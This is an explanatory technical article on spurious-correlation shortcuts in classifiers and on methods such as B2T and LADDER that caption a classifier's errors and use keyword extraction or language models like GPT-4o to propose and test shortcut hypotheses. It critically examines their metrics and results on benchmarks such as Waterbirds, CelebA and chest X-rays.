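# Language models that propose shortcut hypotheses from a classifier's errors

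## What a shortcut hypothesis claims

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or sentences, into a fixed set of classes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn to sort from examples that people have labelled. There is usually more than one way to sort those examples correctly. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a toy task of telling stars from moons. In their training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. A network could label every image correctly by shape, by counting white pixels (the moons were smaller) or by position. The simple network they trained used position, and its accuracy fell to chance when they moved the shapes.

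A rule like that is a shortcut, a decision rule that works on the training data by using a cue that is not part of the intended task. The cue is the property of the input that the rule uses, here the position. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia well on X-rays from the hospitals it had trained on but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than others.

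One way to find out which cue a classifier uses is to collect its mistakes, describe them in words and ask a language model what they have in common. The model's answer is a shortcut hypothesis, a claim that the classifier relies on a specific cue for a specific class. For example, the hypothesis might be that a bird classifier relies on a water background to recognise waterbirds.

### Birds on backgrounds, and the word "never"

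The bird example comes from Waterbirds, a benchmark that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs in CUB, a collection covering 200 species, and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, so only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. The link between water and "waterbird" is a spurious correlation, an association between a cue and a label that holds in the data but is not part of the task.

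A ResNet50, a standard image network, reached 97.3% average accuracy on this task. That average weights each combination of bird and background by its share of the training data, so rare combinations barely affect it. The network's worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the combination where it did worst, was 60.0%. Waterbirds is still in use. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) includes a prompt instructing Qwen3-VL, a model that takes both images and text, to name the type of bird and ignore the background.

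The text example comes from natural language inference, in which a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The big datasets for this task came from crowd workers, who received a first sentence and wrote a second one for each label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the first sentence describes a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock. To contradict it, a worker wrote that she is *not* taking money for any of her sticks. Negation is a quick way to contradict a sentence, and enough workers used it that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became strong signs of the contradiction label.

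Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artifacts, which are spurious correlations left in a dataset by the way people wrote or labelled its examples. They point out that these artifacts don't make any individual example wrong. The woman's sentence is a contradiction, and the problem is the mix of examples in the dataset. Sagawa and colleagues trained the text network BERT on MultiNLI, one of these datasets, and measured 82.5% accuracy on average and 65.7% on the combination of label and negation where it did worst.

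### From errors to a hypothesis

The usual pipeline has four steps.

1. Collect the errors. The error set holds the examples of a class that the classifier gets wrong, usually set against those it gets right. It has to come from data the network has not memorised. The ResNet50 above classified every training image correctly, waterbirds on land included, so its training errors would have been an empty set. Researchers therefore take held-out images, or do as *Just Train Twice* (2021) does and stop the training early. (That method retrains a network with extra weight on its own errors, and its analysis of real error sets is useful below.)
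2. Put the errors into text. For images this means running a captioning model. Misclassified sentences are text already.
3. Propose a cue. A language model, the proposer, reads the text and writes hypotheses, often as predicates: statements true or false of a single example, such as "the second sentence contains 'never'".
4. Check the cue. A validator, which may be a model, a program or a person, judges whether the hypothesis holds on given examples.

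Kim, Mo and colleagues, in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, propose hypotheses with a keyword-extraction algorithm instead of a language model. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, ask GPT-4o to look for suspicious surface patterns in ordinary, unlabelled training sentences rather than in the classifier's errors.

### Frequency, correlation, reliance

The hypothesis "The classifier uses water to recognise waterbirds" combines three claims, so it is unclear exactly what the last step should check. Evidence for one claim is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

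The frequency claim is about mistakes. Among the examples of one class, the cue is more common in the errors than in the correct predictions:

P(cue | class, error) > P(cue | class, correct)

The correlation claim is about the training data. Examples with the cue carry some label more often, or less often, than examples in general:

P(label | cue) ≠ P(label)

A shortcut hypothesis claims that a classifier relies on a cue, meaning that its prediction changes when the cue changes and everything else stays the same. A correlation between the cue and the label is a property of the data, whether or not anyone trains a classifier on it. The cue's frequency and its correlation with the label are at best grounds for suspecting reliance.

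The stars and moons example shows that a classifier need not rely on a correlation in its data. Geirhos and colleagues distinguish the shortcut opportunity, which lies in the data, from the rule a network learns. Their fully connected network learned the position rule. They note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in the image, could not have taken that shortcut if trained on the same images.

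*UNMASK* reports the same situation with real text classifiers. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT and its more heavily pretrained successor RoBERTa on the same MultiNLI data, so any correlation was equally available to both. They picked ten cues that correlated with a label, had GPT-4o edit each cue out of sentence pairs while keeping the correct label (a counterfactual edit), and measured whether the classifier's probabilities changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa on six. One cue that only BERT used was "no" or "none" in the second sentence combined with a word like "there" or "is" in the first. Removing it lowered BERT's probability for contradiction by 6.8 percentage points on average and had no detectable effect on RoBERTa. The RoBERTa results for the other two cues that only BERT used are less certain because they are based on 75 and 47 edited pairs.

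The strength of a correlation was also a poor guide to whether the networks relied on a cue. Ravuru and Srivastava measure this strength by the odds ratio, the odds of the label when the cue is present divided by the odds when it is absent. A plain list of negation words in the second sentence had the lowest odds ratio of the ten cues, 2.86, and both networks relied on it. The cue with the highest, 10.01, failed the test on both. *UNMASK* presents this as a strong correlation that neither model exploits. That seems too confident, and "undecided" would be fairer, because only 27 edited pairs were available and the average drop, 7.4 points, was about as large as for cues that passed.

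Their formal definition of a spurious correlation is also just the inequality above, so it would cover the word "superb" in a favourable film review, which nobody would call a shortcut. The pipeline found ten strongly correlated word patterns in each of two sentiment datasets, and BERT relied on none of the thirteen that could be tested. But if an edit has to keep the review favourable, the rest of the review still contains praise, so a null result is roughly what one would expect.

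### Errors show the cue's opposite

To see how far frequency can take us, here is a constructed example. A classifier receives 200 images of waterbirds, 160 on water and 40 on land, with these results:

| Background | Images | Errors | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 160 | 8 | 152 |
| Land | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Share on land | 20% | 71% | 12% |

Land appears in 20 of the 28 errors but only 20 of the 172 correct predictions, so the frequency claim holds for land by a wide margin. The classifier fails on half of the land images, compared with 14% of all images. This makes "waterbirds on land" an error slice, which is a describable subset with an error rate well above average.

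If the classifier is using a shortcut, "land" is frequent in the captions of misclassified waterbirds because the classifier relies on water, not land, to recognise waterbirds, and it gets wrong the ones pictured without water. Kim and colleagues say in a footnote that the keywords they extract are the opposite of the biased concept. Their captions of misclassified waterbirds yield "forest" and "bamboo", and those of misclassified landbirds yield "ocean". For a classifier of blond hair, the errors in the blond class yield "man", since most of the blond people in the training photographs are women.

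With more than two classes, a cue may have no obvious opposite, so it helps to look at the wrong answer the classifier gave. Kim and colleagues found "flower" in the captions of ants that a classifier took for bees, so flower is the suspected cue for "bee". Land is likewise a possible cue for "landbird", but the table doesn't show whether the classifier relies on land or on water. It may misclassify a waterbird in a forest because the water is missing or because it treats the forest as evidence for "landbird". Distinguishing the two would require a third background, such as plain grey.

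In the text example, the misclassified contradictions tend to lack negation words, and a missing word is hard to spot in a list of sentences. *Just Train Twice* compares how often each kind of example occurs in the error set and in the training data. Contradictions without negation words are 1.35 times as common in the error set, and contradictions with them are 0.19 times as common. Negation words turn up in the errors of another class, since neutral pairs containing one are 2.2 times as common in the error set as in the training data.

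Real error sets are also much messier than the constructed one. On Waterbirds, *Just Train Twice* found waterbirds on land in the error set at 15.9 times their normal rate, but they still made up only 19.1% of it. Waterbirds on water appeared at 2.4 times their normal rate, and because they are by far the larger group, the published figures imply that they filled about half of the set. Nearly three in four misclassified waterbirds would therefore have had water behind them. Land stands out only by comparison with waterbirds as a whole, among which it is much rarer, so an error set needs the correct predictions next to it.

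Another limit is that a shortcut produces errors only on images where the cue and the class don't match. If all 200 images had shown water, the classifier could have relied on water completely, and the error set would not have revealed it. Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds images themselves, which let them split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets. In datasets of existing images, the held-out examples are usually as skewed as the training examples. A method that recovers "forest" from Waterbirds has therefore had unusually many images of waterbirds in forests to work with.

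### Rival explanations of an error set

Suppose the table is real and the captions are accurate. The 20 errors on land may still have nothing to do with the background.

The labels may be wrong. If annotators mistook some forest birds for waterbirds, a classifier that answers "landbird" is right, and land is frequent among its "errors" because that is where landbirds live. Kim and colleagues found such mistakes in ImageNet, a very large photo collection, where the keyword "bee" for misclassified flies led them to pictures of bees labelled "fly". Other keywords, such as "desk", pointed to scenes with several objects, where more than one label would have been defensible. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) estimates that 12.3% of the wildlife images in ImageNet-1k are wrongly labelled, and that in 16 classes at least half are. CUB also has faulty labels, which *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020)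 corrected, though confusing one gull with another does no harm in Waterbirds, where both count as waterbirds. Wrong labels collect in the error set because a good classifier will disagree with them. *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (2022) therefore removes outliers from the error set before retraining on it.

Alternatively, the examples may be rare or hard. Birds in a bamboo forest could be half hidden behind the stems, in which case a classifier that didn't use the background would misclassify them too. A rare label can have a similar effect. *Just Train Twice* suggests this is why the error set contains so many waterbirds on water, where the spurious correlation should have helped. Only 23% of the training images show a waterbird, so a network that has not finished training may be slow to predict that label. In the constructed table, the 8 errors on water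 need an explanation of this sort, whatever explains the other 20.

The last rival explanation is distribution shift, where the test examples differ in kind from the training examples. Kim and colleagues ran a classifier trained on ordinary photographs on artistic renderings and artificially corrupted images, and got the keywords "illustration" and "snow". On household objects from countries of varying income, they got "cave" for wardrobes, since wardrobes in poorer homes often stand in dark rooms. Removing the snow from an image might well correct the prediction, and in that sense the classifier is sensitive to snow. But it need not have learned a rule that leads from snow to a particular class, and a shortcut hypothesis has to name such a rule. Kim and colleagues use "bias" for both spurious correlations and distribution shifts, and define it as an attribute whose images the classifier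 often gets wrong. By that definition, their keywords amount to the frequency claim, and the final judgment is left to the user.

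## Captioning misclassified images and extracting keywords

Bias-to-Text (B2T), published by Kim and colleagues in 2024, extracts keywords from descriptions of misclassified images. Like the pipelines that use a language model, it turns errors into text, proposes cues and checks them, but no part of it reasons about the errors. One neural network describes the images, a statistical algorithm picks keywords from the descriptions, and another network measures how well each keyword fits the images. B2T is therefore the baseline for judging whether a language model improves the results.

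### From images to twenty keywords

B2T needs a trained classifier and a validation set, and usually processes one class at a time. A captioning model writes a sentence about each image in the class. Kim and colleagues used ClipCap, which was trained on Conceptual Captions, a collection of web images with descriptions. ClipCap receives only one image at a time, so it has no information about the class, the classifier's prediction or the other errors. Its captions are short and often odd, such as "a bird in the forest" and "biological species in a bamboo forest" for misclassified waterbirds.

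An algorithm called YAKE then ranks words and phrases in the captions of the misclassified images by simple statistics, such as how often and where they occur. Kim and colleagues allowed phrases of up to three words and kept at most 20 keywords per class. They set YAKE's deduplication threshold to 0.9, so it drops a candidate only if it is nearly identical to a keyword already on the list. For example, it keeps both "species" and "biological species". Plain word counts and another algorithm, FRAKE, produced much the same lists. All three methods extracted "man" for blond people, "forest" for waterbirds and "water" for landbirds.

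Because YAKE processes only the captions of the errors, "bird" and "person" appear in the waterbird list along with "forest", and the next step has to separate them. The steps run quickly on a single RTX 3090 graphics card. For the 19,867 validation images of CelebA (photographs of celebrities), captioning took about half an hour, extracting keywords took 5 seconds, and scoring them took 33 seconds.

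### The CLIP score

CLIP is a network that converts both images and text into vectors, so that an image and a fitting description point in similar directions. Write f_image(x) for the vector of an image x and f_text(a) for the vector of a keyword a, both scaled to length 1. The similarity between a keyword and a set D of images is the average of their dot products:

sim(a, D) = (1/|D|) Σ f_image(x) · f_text(a), summed over the images x in D

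The CLIP score compares two such averages:

score(a) = sim(a, D_wrong) − sim(a, D_correct)

D_wrong contains the class's validation images that the classifier got wrong, and D_correct contains those it got right. A positive score means the keyword fits the misclassified images better than the correctly classified ones.

For waterbirds, Kim and colleagues report scores of 2.85 for "bamboo", 2.27 for "forest", −0.09 for "species" and −0.17 for "bird". "Bird" and "species" describe every image in the class, so their similarity is about the same in both sets and the subtraction leaves a score near zero. "Bamboo" has a positive score because it fits some images much better than others, and those images are more common among the errors.

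Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so the score as defined can't exceed 2, yet one published score is 7.01. Kim and colleagues must have multiplied their scores, most likely by 100. If so, the 2.85 for "bamboo" is a difference of 0.0285, which could come from an average similarity of 0.2285 for the errors and 0.2000 for the correct predictions.

The formula can also be rearranged. If m_wrong and m_correct are the average image vectors of the two sets, then

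score(a) = (m_wrong − m_correct) · f_text(a)

Each class has a single direction, from its average correct image to its average misclassified one, and the score measures how far a keyword lies along that direction. If half of the errors came from forests and half from city streets, the direction would blend the two, and the keywords "forest" and "street" would each typically score lower than if all the errors had come from that one setting.

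### Checking the score

To test whether the CLIP score identifies real weaknesses, Kim and colleagues computed what they call subgroup accuracy. They ranked the images of a class by CLIP similarity to a keyword and calculated the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correctly classified image is more similar to the keyword than a randomly chosen misclassified one. A keyword unrelated to the errors gets 0.5. "Bamboo" (0.29) and "forest" (0.25) were well below that, while "species" (0.54) and "bird" (0.50) were close to it. Across all the waterbird keywords, the correlation between CLIP score and AUROC was −0.95, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign that the score reflects how severe a bias is.

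I would expect a correlation like that almost regardless of the classifier.

 The two numbers summarise the same two lists of CLIP similarities, one as a difference of averages and the other as a comparison of ranks. If the similarities in both lists follow bell curves with the same spread σ, then

AUROC = Φ(−s / (σ√2))

where s is the unscaled CLIP score and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A higher score then means a lower AUROC as a matter of arithmetic. The check can't reveal whether CLIP recognises bamboo in the first place, because CLIP similarity also defines the subgroups. If CLIP mistook reeds for bamboo, both numbers would be wrong together.

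The appendix allows a more independent check. For each keyword, Kim and colleagues list the CLIP score and an accuracy, apparently for the images whose captions contain the keyword, since "biological", "species" and "biological species" all have exactly 74.2%. The scores differ slightly from those in the main text, with 2.12 for "forest", and "bamboo" is missing. Across the 20 waterbird keywords listed, score and accuracy correlate at only −0.06. This is partly due to "area" and "great bird", which have an accuracy of 0%, presumably on a handful of images. Without them, the correlation is −0.40. Across the landbird keywords, it is −0.57.

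The four waterbird keywords that score above 1 all have lower accuracies than the class as a whole, ranging from 35.7% to 62.5% compared with 75.6%. But "branch" scores little more than half as high as "forest", even though the classifier does far worse on it (35.7% compared with 61.5%). The score seems useful for discarding words like "bird", but much less useful for ranking the remaining cues.

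### What B2T found

These are some of the keywords from the appendix:

| Dataset and class | Accuracy on the class | Keyword | CLIP score | Accuracy with the keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, blond | 86.0% | man | 1.22 | 38.2% |
| Waterbirds, waterbird | 75.6% | forest | 2.12 | 61.5% |
| Waterbirds, landbird | 89.9% | ocean | 3.41 | 44.4% |
| ImageNet-R, all classes | 52.8% | illustration | 1.09 | 20.5% |
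| ImageNet-C (snow), all classes | 64.6% | snow | 1.83 | 54.2% |
| Dollar Street, wardrobe | 60.7% | cave | 1.83 | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, ant | 30.0% | flower | 1.03 | 20.9% |
| ImageNet, horizontal bar | 70.8% | swings | 7.01 | 6.3% |

On CelebA and Waterbirds, B2T recovered cues that the ResNet-50 classifiers were already known to depend on. ImageNet-R (artistic renderings) and ImageNet-C (artificial corruptions) were an easier test. Kim and colleagues mixed images from each with an equal number of ordinary ImageNet photographs and ran B2T on all classes together. The classifier fails more often on the altered images, so keywords describing how they differ from ordinary photographs will tend to score well.

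Dollar Street (a collection of household-object images) and ImageNet had no known shortcut to recover. The wardrobe result rests on captions such as "the cave is full of surprises" for a picture of a wardrobe, so a keyword can name something that is not in the image. Five of the ten wardrobe keywords have an accuracy of 0%, which again suggests very small groups.

Kim and colleagues infer that the classifier associates flowers with bees because "flower" is the keyword for ants misclassified as bees. The evidence is thin. Accuracy on ants falls from 30.0% to 20.9% when the caption mentions a flower, but it falls further, to 19.1%, when the caption mentions a tree, which has no special link to bees. The score also pools all misclassified ants, whatever label the classifier gave them, so it can't show that flowers lead to "bee" in particular. Showing that would require counting how often the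 classifier gives each wrong label to ants with and without flowers.

The ImageNet classifier was CLIP itself, used "zero-shot", meaning it assigns an image to the class whose name fits best, without training on ImageNet's labels. If it does associate flowers with bees, it probably learned this from its own training data and not from ImageNet. ClipCap also builds on CLIP's image vectors, so the classifier, the captions and the score may share mistakes. "Bee" is one of the keywords for ants, which could mean that the pictures contained bees or that ClipCap made the same error as the classifier.

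The highest score in the lists, 7.01 for "swings", may not indicate a shortcut either. One of the images that contributed to it has the label "horizontal bar", the prediction "swing" and the caption "person on a swing in the playground". If the caption is accurate, the prediction is correct, or at least as good as the label.

### Labelling images with the keywords

A stronger test uses the true group labels of CelebA and Waterbirds. Kim and colleagues turned keywords into prompts, such as "a photo of a bird in a forest", and used CLIP to assign each image to the group whose prompts matched it best. For Waterbirds, they used "forest", "woods", "tree" and "branch" for land, and words such as "ocean", "beach" and "boat" for water.

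They compared this with three methods that look for the same groups without words. *Just Train Twice* supplied the classifier's confidence as a signal. Domino clusters images by their CLIP vectors, labels and predictions, and Failure Direction fits a boundary between errors and correct predictions in CLIP's vector space. Kim and colleagues report that B2T beat all three by a wide margin and labelled the groups almost perfectly. This is good evidence that the keywords name real groups, but the comparison favours B2T somewhat, because CLIP can search for forests directly once it has the word "forest", while the other methods must infer the group from where the errors lie. The CelebA prompts also included "male", which is not among the 20 extracted keywords.

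An independent test was less favourable to B2T. *ViG-Bias* (Marani, Hanini and colleagues, 2024) measured how many of the ten top-ranked images in a discovered group belonged to it. B2T scored 92.0% on Waterbirds, slightly above Domino's 90.0%, but only 64.0% on CelebA, where Domino scored 87.0%. FACTS, which deliberately strengthens a classifier's dependence on the shortcut cue before looking for groups, scored 100% on both. The measure uses only ten images per group and ignores the rest of the ranking, so this result and the earlier one can both be right.

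Marani and colleagues also object that B2T's keywords reflect only the dominant spurious feature of each class, and they left B2T out of their tests on NICO++, where a class can have several such features. Kim and colleagues, however, claim that B2T finds multiple biases. B2T's twenty keywords could cover several cues, but the method scores them all along one direction, which favours the cue behind most of the errors.

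The keywords can also help repair a classifier. Kim and colleagues used them to assign training images to groups and then retrained with group DRO, a method from Sagawa and colleagues that minimises the loss on the worst group. They tested this on photographs of cats and dogs taken indoors and outdoors. In the version of the dataset with the strongest spurious correlation, worst-group accuracy rose from 37.5% to 51.6%, close to the 52.6% achieved with the true group labels.

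Successful retraining doesn't show that every keyword is useful, however. On CelebA, retraining with "man" gave a worst-group accuracy of 90.4%, and adding the meaningless keyword "face" only lowered it to 90.0%. Kim and colleagues present this tolerance as a strength, since nobody has to remove the bad keywords first.

### Other models and a replication

Kim and colleagues repeated the extraction with BLIP, BLIP-2, CoCa and LLaVA 1.5 in place of ClipCap for captioning, and with OpenCLIP, BLIP and BLIP-2 in place of CLIP for scoring. They found the keywords reasonably robust to these changes, and kept ClipCap because it performed well and ran fast. They expected more advanced models such as GPT-4 to improve the results.

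*Revisiting B2T* (El Kayouhi et al., 2025) tried to reproduce the B2T results with the public code and its own reimplementations. The paper confirmed that B2T extracts bias keywords from captions, can tell whether a word represents a bias, and outperforms the other discovery methods. It only partly confirmed that adding the keywords to CLIP's prompts improves CLIP's classifications. It rejected the claim that B2T finds labelling errors, because B2T failed to turn up relevant ones. The mislabelled bees from the previous section may be real, but B2T is not a dependable way to find similar errors.

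### What a keyword leaves out

The captioning and scoring models may have biases, and Kim and colleagues warn users not to rely on the captions without human judgment. Both models also learned mostly from everyday photographs. ClipCap's captions for chest X-rays mentioned a patient with a "broken nose", and its captions for satellite images were true but useless, such as "a city from the air". Kim and colleagues conclude that these fields need a specialised captioning model.

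Better captions would not remove every limit, because some cues, such as position, don't fit into a keyword. A classifier that tells stars from moons by their place in the image will misclassify a star in the wrong corner, but the caption will probably just mention a star. Marani and colleagues try to add some of this missing information by masking each image before captioning, leaving only the regions that most influenced the classifier. This raised B2T's precision from 92% to 97% on Waterbirds and from 64% to 70% on CelebA. The caption still doesn't give the region's location, and Marani and colleagues note that the approach can't detect cues with no location, such as a change in brightness across the whole image.

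Keywords also don't show when two attributes cause errors only in combination. Suppose a classifier correctly labels waterbirds standing on land and waterbirds flying over water, but fails on those flying over land. "Land" and "flying" might both score well as separate keywords. A full sentence could describe the combination, and later systems such as LADDER give the text to a language model that can write such a sentence.

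The most serious gap in this method is that captions are unlikely to mention a missing cue. For example, the X-ray classifier that relied on a metal token would fail on scans without one, but captions of those scans probably wouldn't mention the token. B2T avoids this problem on CelebA and Waterbirds because the missing cue has an opposite that captions can name.

Strongly negative scores can sometimes help identify the cue, since they belong to words that fit the correctly classified images better. For the blond class, the lowest score is −1.28, for "actress", which comes close to naming the cue. For toilet seats, the lowest score is −4.70, for "toilet", but this is more likely because the classifier does better when the object is clearly visible. YAKE also draws its candidates only from the captions of misclassified images, so a cue that doesn't appear in those captions gets no score.

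In *BiasEdit*, Seo, Park and colleagues (2026) similarly object that finding the opposite of a bias is not the same as identifying the bias. Their method has a vision-language model list keywords for every training image, without using a classifier's errors. For each class, it keeps the keywords that make the class more likely, then selects the one with the highest mutual information, meaning its presence or absence most reduces uncertainty about whether an image belongs to the class. On a set of faces labelled young or old, it selected "woman" for "young". The method names the cue directly and works even if every training image fits the spurious correlation. But because the selection doesn't use a classifier, it is evidence that the keyword correlates with the class, not that a classifier relies on it.

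## Asking a language model to explain the captions

A user given twenty keywords must still work out which cue, if any, "bamboo", "forest" and "branch" point to. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) gives that job to the language model GPT-4o. It also reverses the subtraction in B2T, so that the text describes what the correctly classified images have and the misclassified ones lack. This helps when a missing cue leads to errors, since a report on an X-ray with a chest tube may well mention the tube.

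### From features to hypotheses

An image classifier such as a ResNet consists of a feature extractor Φ, which turns an image into a vector, and a final linear layer, which turns that vector into class scores. B2T ignores both parts and compares images by their CLIP vectors. LADDER starts from the classifier's own features and learns a map from them into the shared image-text space:

π(z) = Wᵀz + b

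LADDER chooses W and b to minimise the average squared distance between π(Φ(x)) and the image-text model's vector for x, over the training images x. The image-text model is CLIP for photographs, CXR-CLIP for chest X-rays and Mammo-CLIP for mammograms. If the classifier has discarded some property of the image, π can't recover it. The differences that LADDER finds should therefore concern things the classifier represents, although the classifier may represent a cue without relying on it.

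For each class, LADDER then subtracts the average projected vector of the errors from that of the correct predictions:

Δ = mean of π(Φ(x)) over correct images − mean of π(Φ(x)) over misclassified images

The method computes the dot product Δ · f_text(t) for every sentence t in a collection of text and keeps the sentences with the highest values. Ghosh and colleagues keep 200 sentences for photographs and 100 for medical images.

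The retrieved sentences may not describe the images under test. For photographs, they are captions of the validation images, written by the captioning model BLIP. For chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), they come from radiologists' reports on other scans, in a separate collection called MIMIC-CXR. For mammograms, they come from templates, such as "there is a mass in the right breast at anterior depth". Each retrieved sentence is the closest available match to a direction in vector space, so a cue that no sentence mentions can't be retrieved. The mammogram templates cover findings such as masses, calcifications and skin thickening, so they could never lead to a hypothesis about a mark left by the scanner.

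GPT-4o receives the sentences, an explanation of how LADDER selected them, the task (such as "bird species") and the kind of image. The prompt leaves out dataset names and giveaway words such as "water" and "tube". GPT-4o must answer with a list of hypotheses of the form "The classifier is making mistake as it is biased toward <attribute>", so it has no way to answer that there is no bias. For each hypothesis, it writes five test sentences, such as "A bird flying through a bamboo forest".

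The validator in LADDER is a similarity score. If t_H is the average text vector of the five test sentences, then

s_H(x) = π(Φ(x)) · t_H

LADDER treats the images of the class with s_H(x) below a threshold τ as lacking the attribute. It keeps the hypothesis if this subset is an error slice:

e(images with s_H(x) < τ) − e(all images of the class) ≥ 10%

Here e is the error rate. In the constructed table of 200 waterbirds, suppose GPT-4o proposes "water" and the score perfectly separates water backgrounds from land backgrounds. The images below the threshold are then the 40 on land. Their error rate is 50%, compared with 14% for the whole class, so LADDER keeps the hypothesis.

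*A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) defines an error attribute the other way round, as one whose presence goes with a much higher error rate than its absence. In the same table, this definition would select "land", because the error rate is 50% for images on land and 5% for images on water. The arithmetic is equivalent, but under LADDER's definition the selected attribute is the suspected cue itself, so the user doesn't have to work it out as the opposite of "land".

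### Chest tubes and flying birds

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it by draining the air through a tube. A classifier that recognises the tube will find patients already being treated and miss those who need treatment. When Ghosh and colleagues ran LADDER on a ResNet-50 trained on the NIH X-rays, the retrieved sentences mentioned chest tubes, and GPT-4o proposed them as an attribute. The classifier recognised about 98% of pneumothorax cases with tubes and 31% of those without.

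The 31% may exaggerate the problem. Ghosh and colleagues also have annotations of the tubes, and in their comparison of repair methods they put the same kind of classifier's accuracy on pneumothorax patients without tubes at 60.3%. The two results may use different images or decision thresholds. But the similarity score could also produce such a gap by itself, because it reuses the classifier's features. Writing out the projection gives

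s_H(x) = Φ(x) · (W t_H) + b · t_H

The classifier's preference for one class over another is also a dot product of Φ(x) with a fixed vector, plus a constant. If the two vectors point in similar directions, the classifier is likely to misclassify images with a low s_H(x), whether or not they contain the attribute. Test sentences that merely resemble a typical member of the class could therefore pass.

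The results on Waterbirds raise the same suspicion. Ghosh and colleagues report 97.3% accuracy on flying waterbirds and 68.6% on those not flying, although nobody planted flying as a cue. The lower figure almost equals the classifier's worst-group accuracy of 69.1%. Yet many waterbirds that aren't flying should be on water, and this kind of classifier usually gets those right. The score for "flying" may reflect the background instead, perhaps because captions of flying waterbirds tend to mention the sea.

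Some of the hypotheses that pass the slice test are also not shortcuts in the sense used here. For pneumothorax, GPT-4o proposed the size and extent of the air pocket. A large pneumothorax is easier to see, so even a classifier that used no cues outside the task would do better on it. For landbirds, GPT-4o proposed the colour yellow, which is a feature of the bird itself. The slice test cannot distinguish such attributes from a shortcut like a chest tube. In medical applications, Ghosh and colleagues leave it to clinicians to check the hypotheses before anyone uses them to repair a classifier.

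### Two boxes

Keywords can't express relations, so Ghosh and colleagues built a dataset in which the cue is a relation. They added a yellow box and a red box to photographs of birds. In 95% of the training images of class 0, the yellow box was to the left of the red one. In class 1, mostly seabirds, the positions were random. A ResNet-50 learned to use the positions and reached 85.6% average accuracy on test images that broke the pattern half the time.

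GPT-4o's top hypothesis was that the classifier was biased toward the "relative positioning of red and yellow box". The other four hypotheses were biases toward small birds, overlapping boxes, the position of the boxes relative to the bird, and birds on branches.

The captions made this test easier than it looks. Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4o write captions that already described the boxes and their positions, so the test shows that a language model can pick a relation out of sentences that state it. The model could not have found the relation if the captions had said only "a gull on a rock". The winning hypothesis also leaves out which box has to be on the left. Spatial cues may be uncommon in practice, as only 2 of the 124 spurious correlations in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) involve them.

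Still, the coloured boxes are good evidence that reading text about the images helps. Nobody would guess them from the words "bird species classification", and GPT-4o can't have remembered them as a well-known problem with a benchmark, as it might with Waterbirds.

### How much the language model contributes

Ghosh and colleagues compare LADDER with Domino and FACTS by Precision@10, which, like the measure that Marani and colleagues used, rests on the ten top-ranked images in each slice a method found. It takes the best match for each true slice, such as waterbirds on land, and averages over the true slices:

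Precision@10 = (1/l) Σᵢ maxⱼ P₁₀(sᵢ, ŝⱼ)

Here l is the number of true slices, and P₁₀(sᵢ, ŝⱼ) is the share of the top ten images in predicted slice ŝⱼ that belong to true slice sᵢ. LADDER beat both methods. Ghosh and colleagues report a 50% improvement on medical images but don't specify whether they mean percentage points. There was less room for improvement on Waterbirds and CelebA, because FACTS had perfect scores on them in the tests by Marani and colleagues.

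Precision@10 keeps only the best match for each true slice, so false hypotheses don't lower the score, and a method that proposes more slices has more chances to match. A system that proposed one true cue and nine false ones could get a perfect score. The score measures how well a method finds known shortcuts, so a user can't use it to judge how far to trust a given hypothesis on a new dataset.

The comparison also can't isolate the language model's effect, because LADDER differs from Domino and FACTS in several other ways, including how it projects the classifier's features. Ghosh and colleagues swapped the captioning model, the language model and the image-text model one at a time, but no test removed the language model. Running YAKE, B2T's keyword extractor, on the same retrieved sentences would have been a useful baseline.

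Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024, emphasised somewhat different attributes from GPT-4o but agreed on the main ones. All four named ocean and boats for waterbirds, bamboo forest for landbirds and chest tubes for pneumothorax. Classifiers repaired using each model's hypotheses had nearly the same worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA, but GPT-4o and Gemini led to better results on medical images.

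Much of the method's success seems to come from the retrieval step, at least on photographs. The five sentences that Ghosh and colleagues print for landbirds all contain the words "bamboo forest", so any competent reader would propose bamboo forests as the shortcut. The language model's knowledge probably matters more for X-rays, where a report may contain the term "thoracostomy tubes" and the reader has to know that these are chest tubes.

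To repair the classifier, LADDER retrains the final layer once per hypothesis, using held-out images balanced by whether their similarity scores indicate the attribute. For each new image, it uses the layer whose hypothesis fits best. Worst-group accuracy rose from 69.1% to 91.4% on Waterbirds and from 60.3% to 76.2% on the NIH X-rays. As with B2T, these gains show that some of the hypotheses are useful, but they don't establish that every hypothesis is true.

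Small differences in the paper's results deserve little weight, because some of its numbers conflict. With captions from GPT-4o instead of BLIP, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after repair is 93.1% in a table and 94.5% in the text. Another table lists "black ant" as an attribute for ImageNet's "horizontal bar" class, with accuracies almost identical to those listed for ants. This looks like a copying mistake.

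The language model costs little to run. It reads only text, once per class, and Ghosh and colleagues put the total for all their classifiers at about $28. For one pass over the six datasets, with one classifier each, GPT-4o used about 33,000 input tokens (word fragments) and cost $2.51. The same job cost $0.05 with Llama. These figures exclude training the classifiers and captioning the images.

### Metadata, and a version without captions

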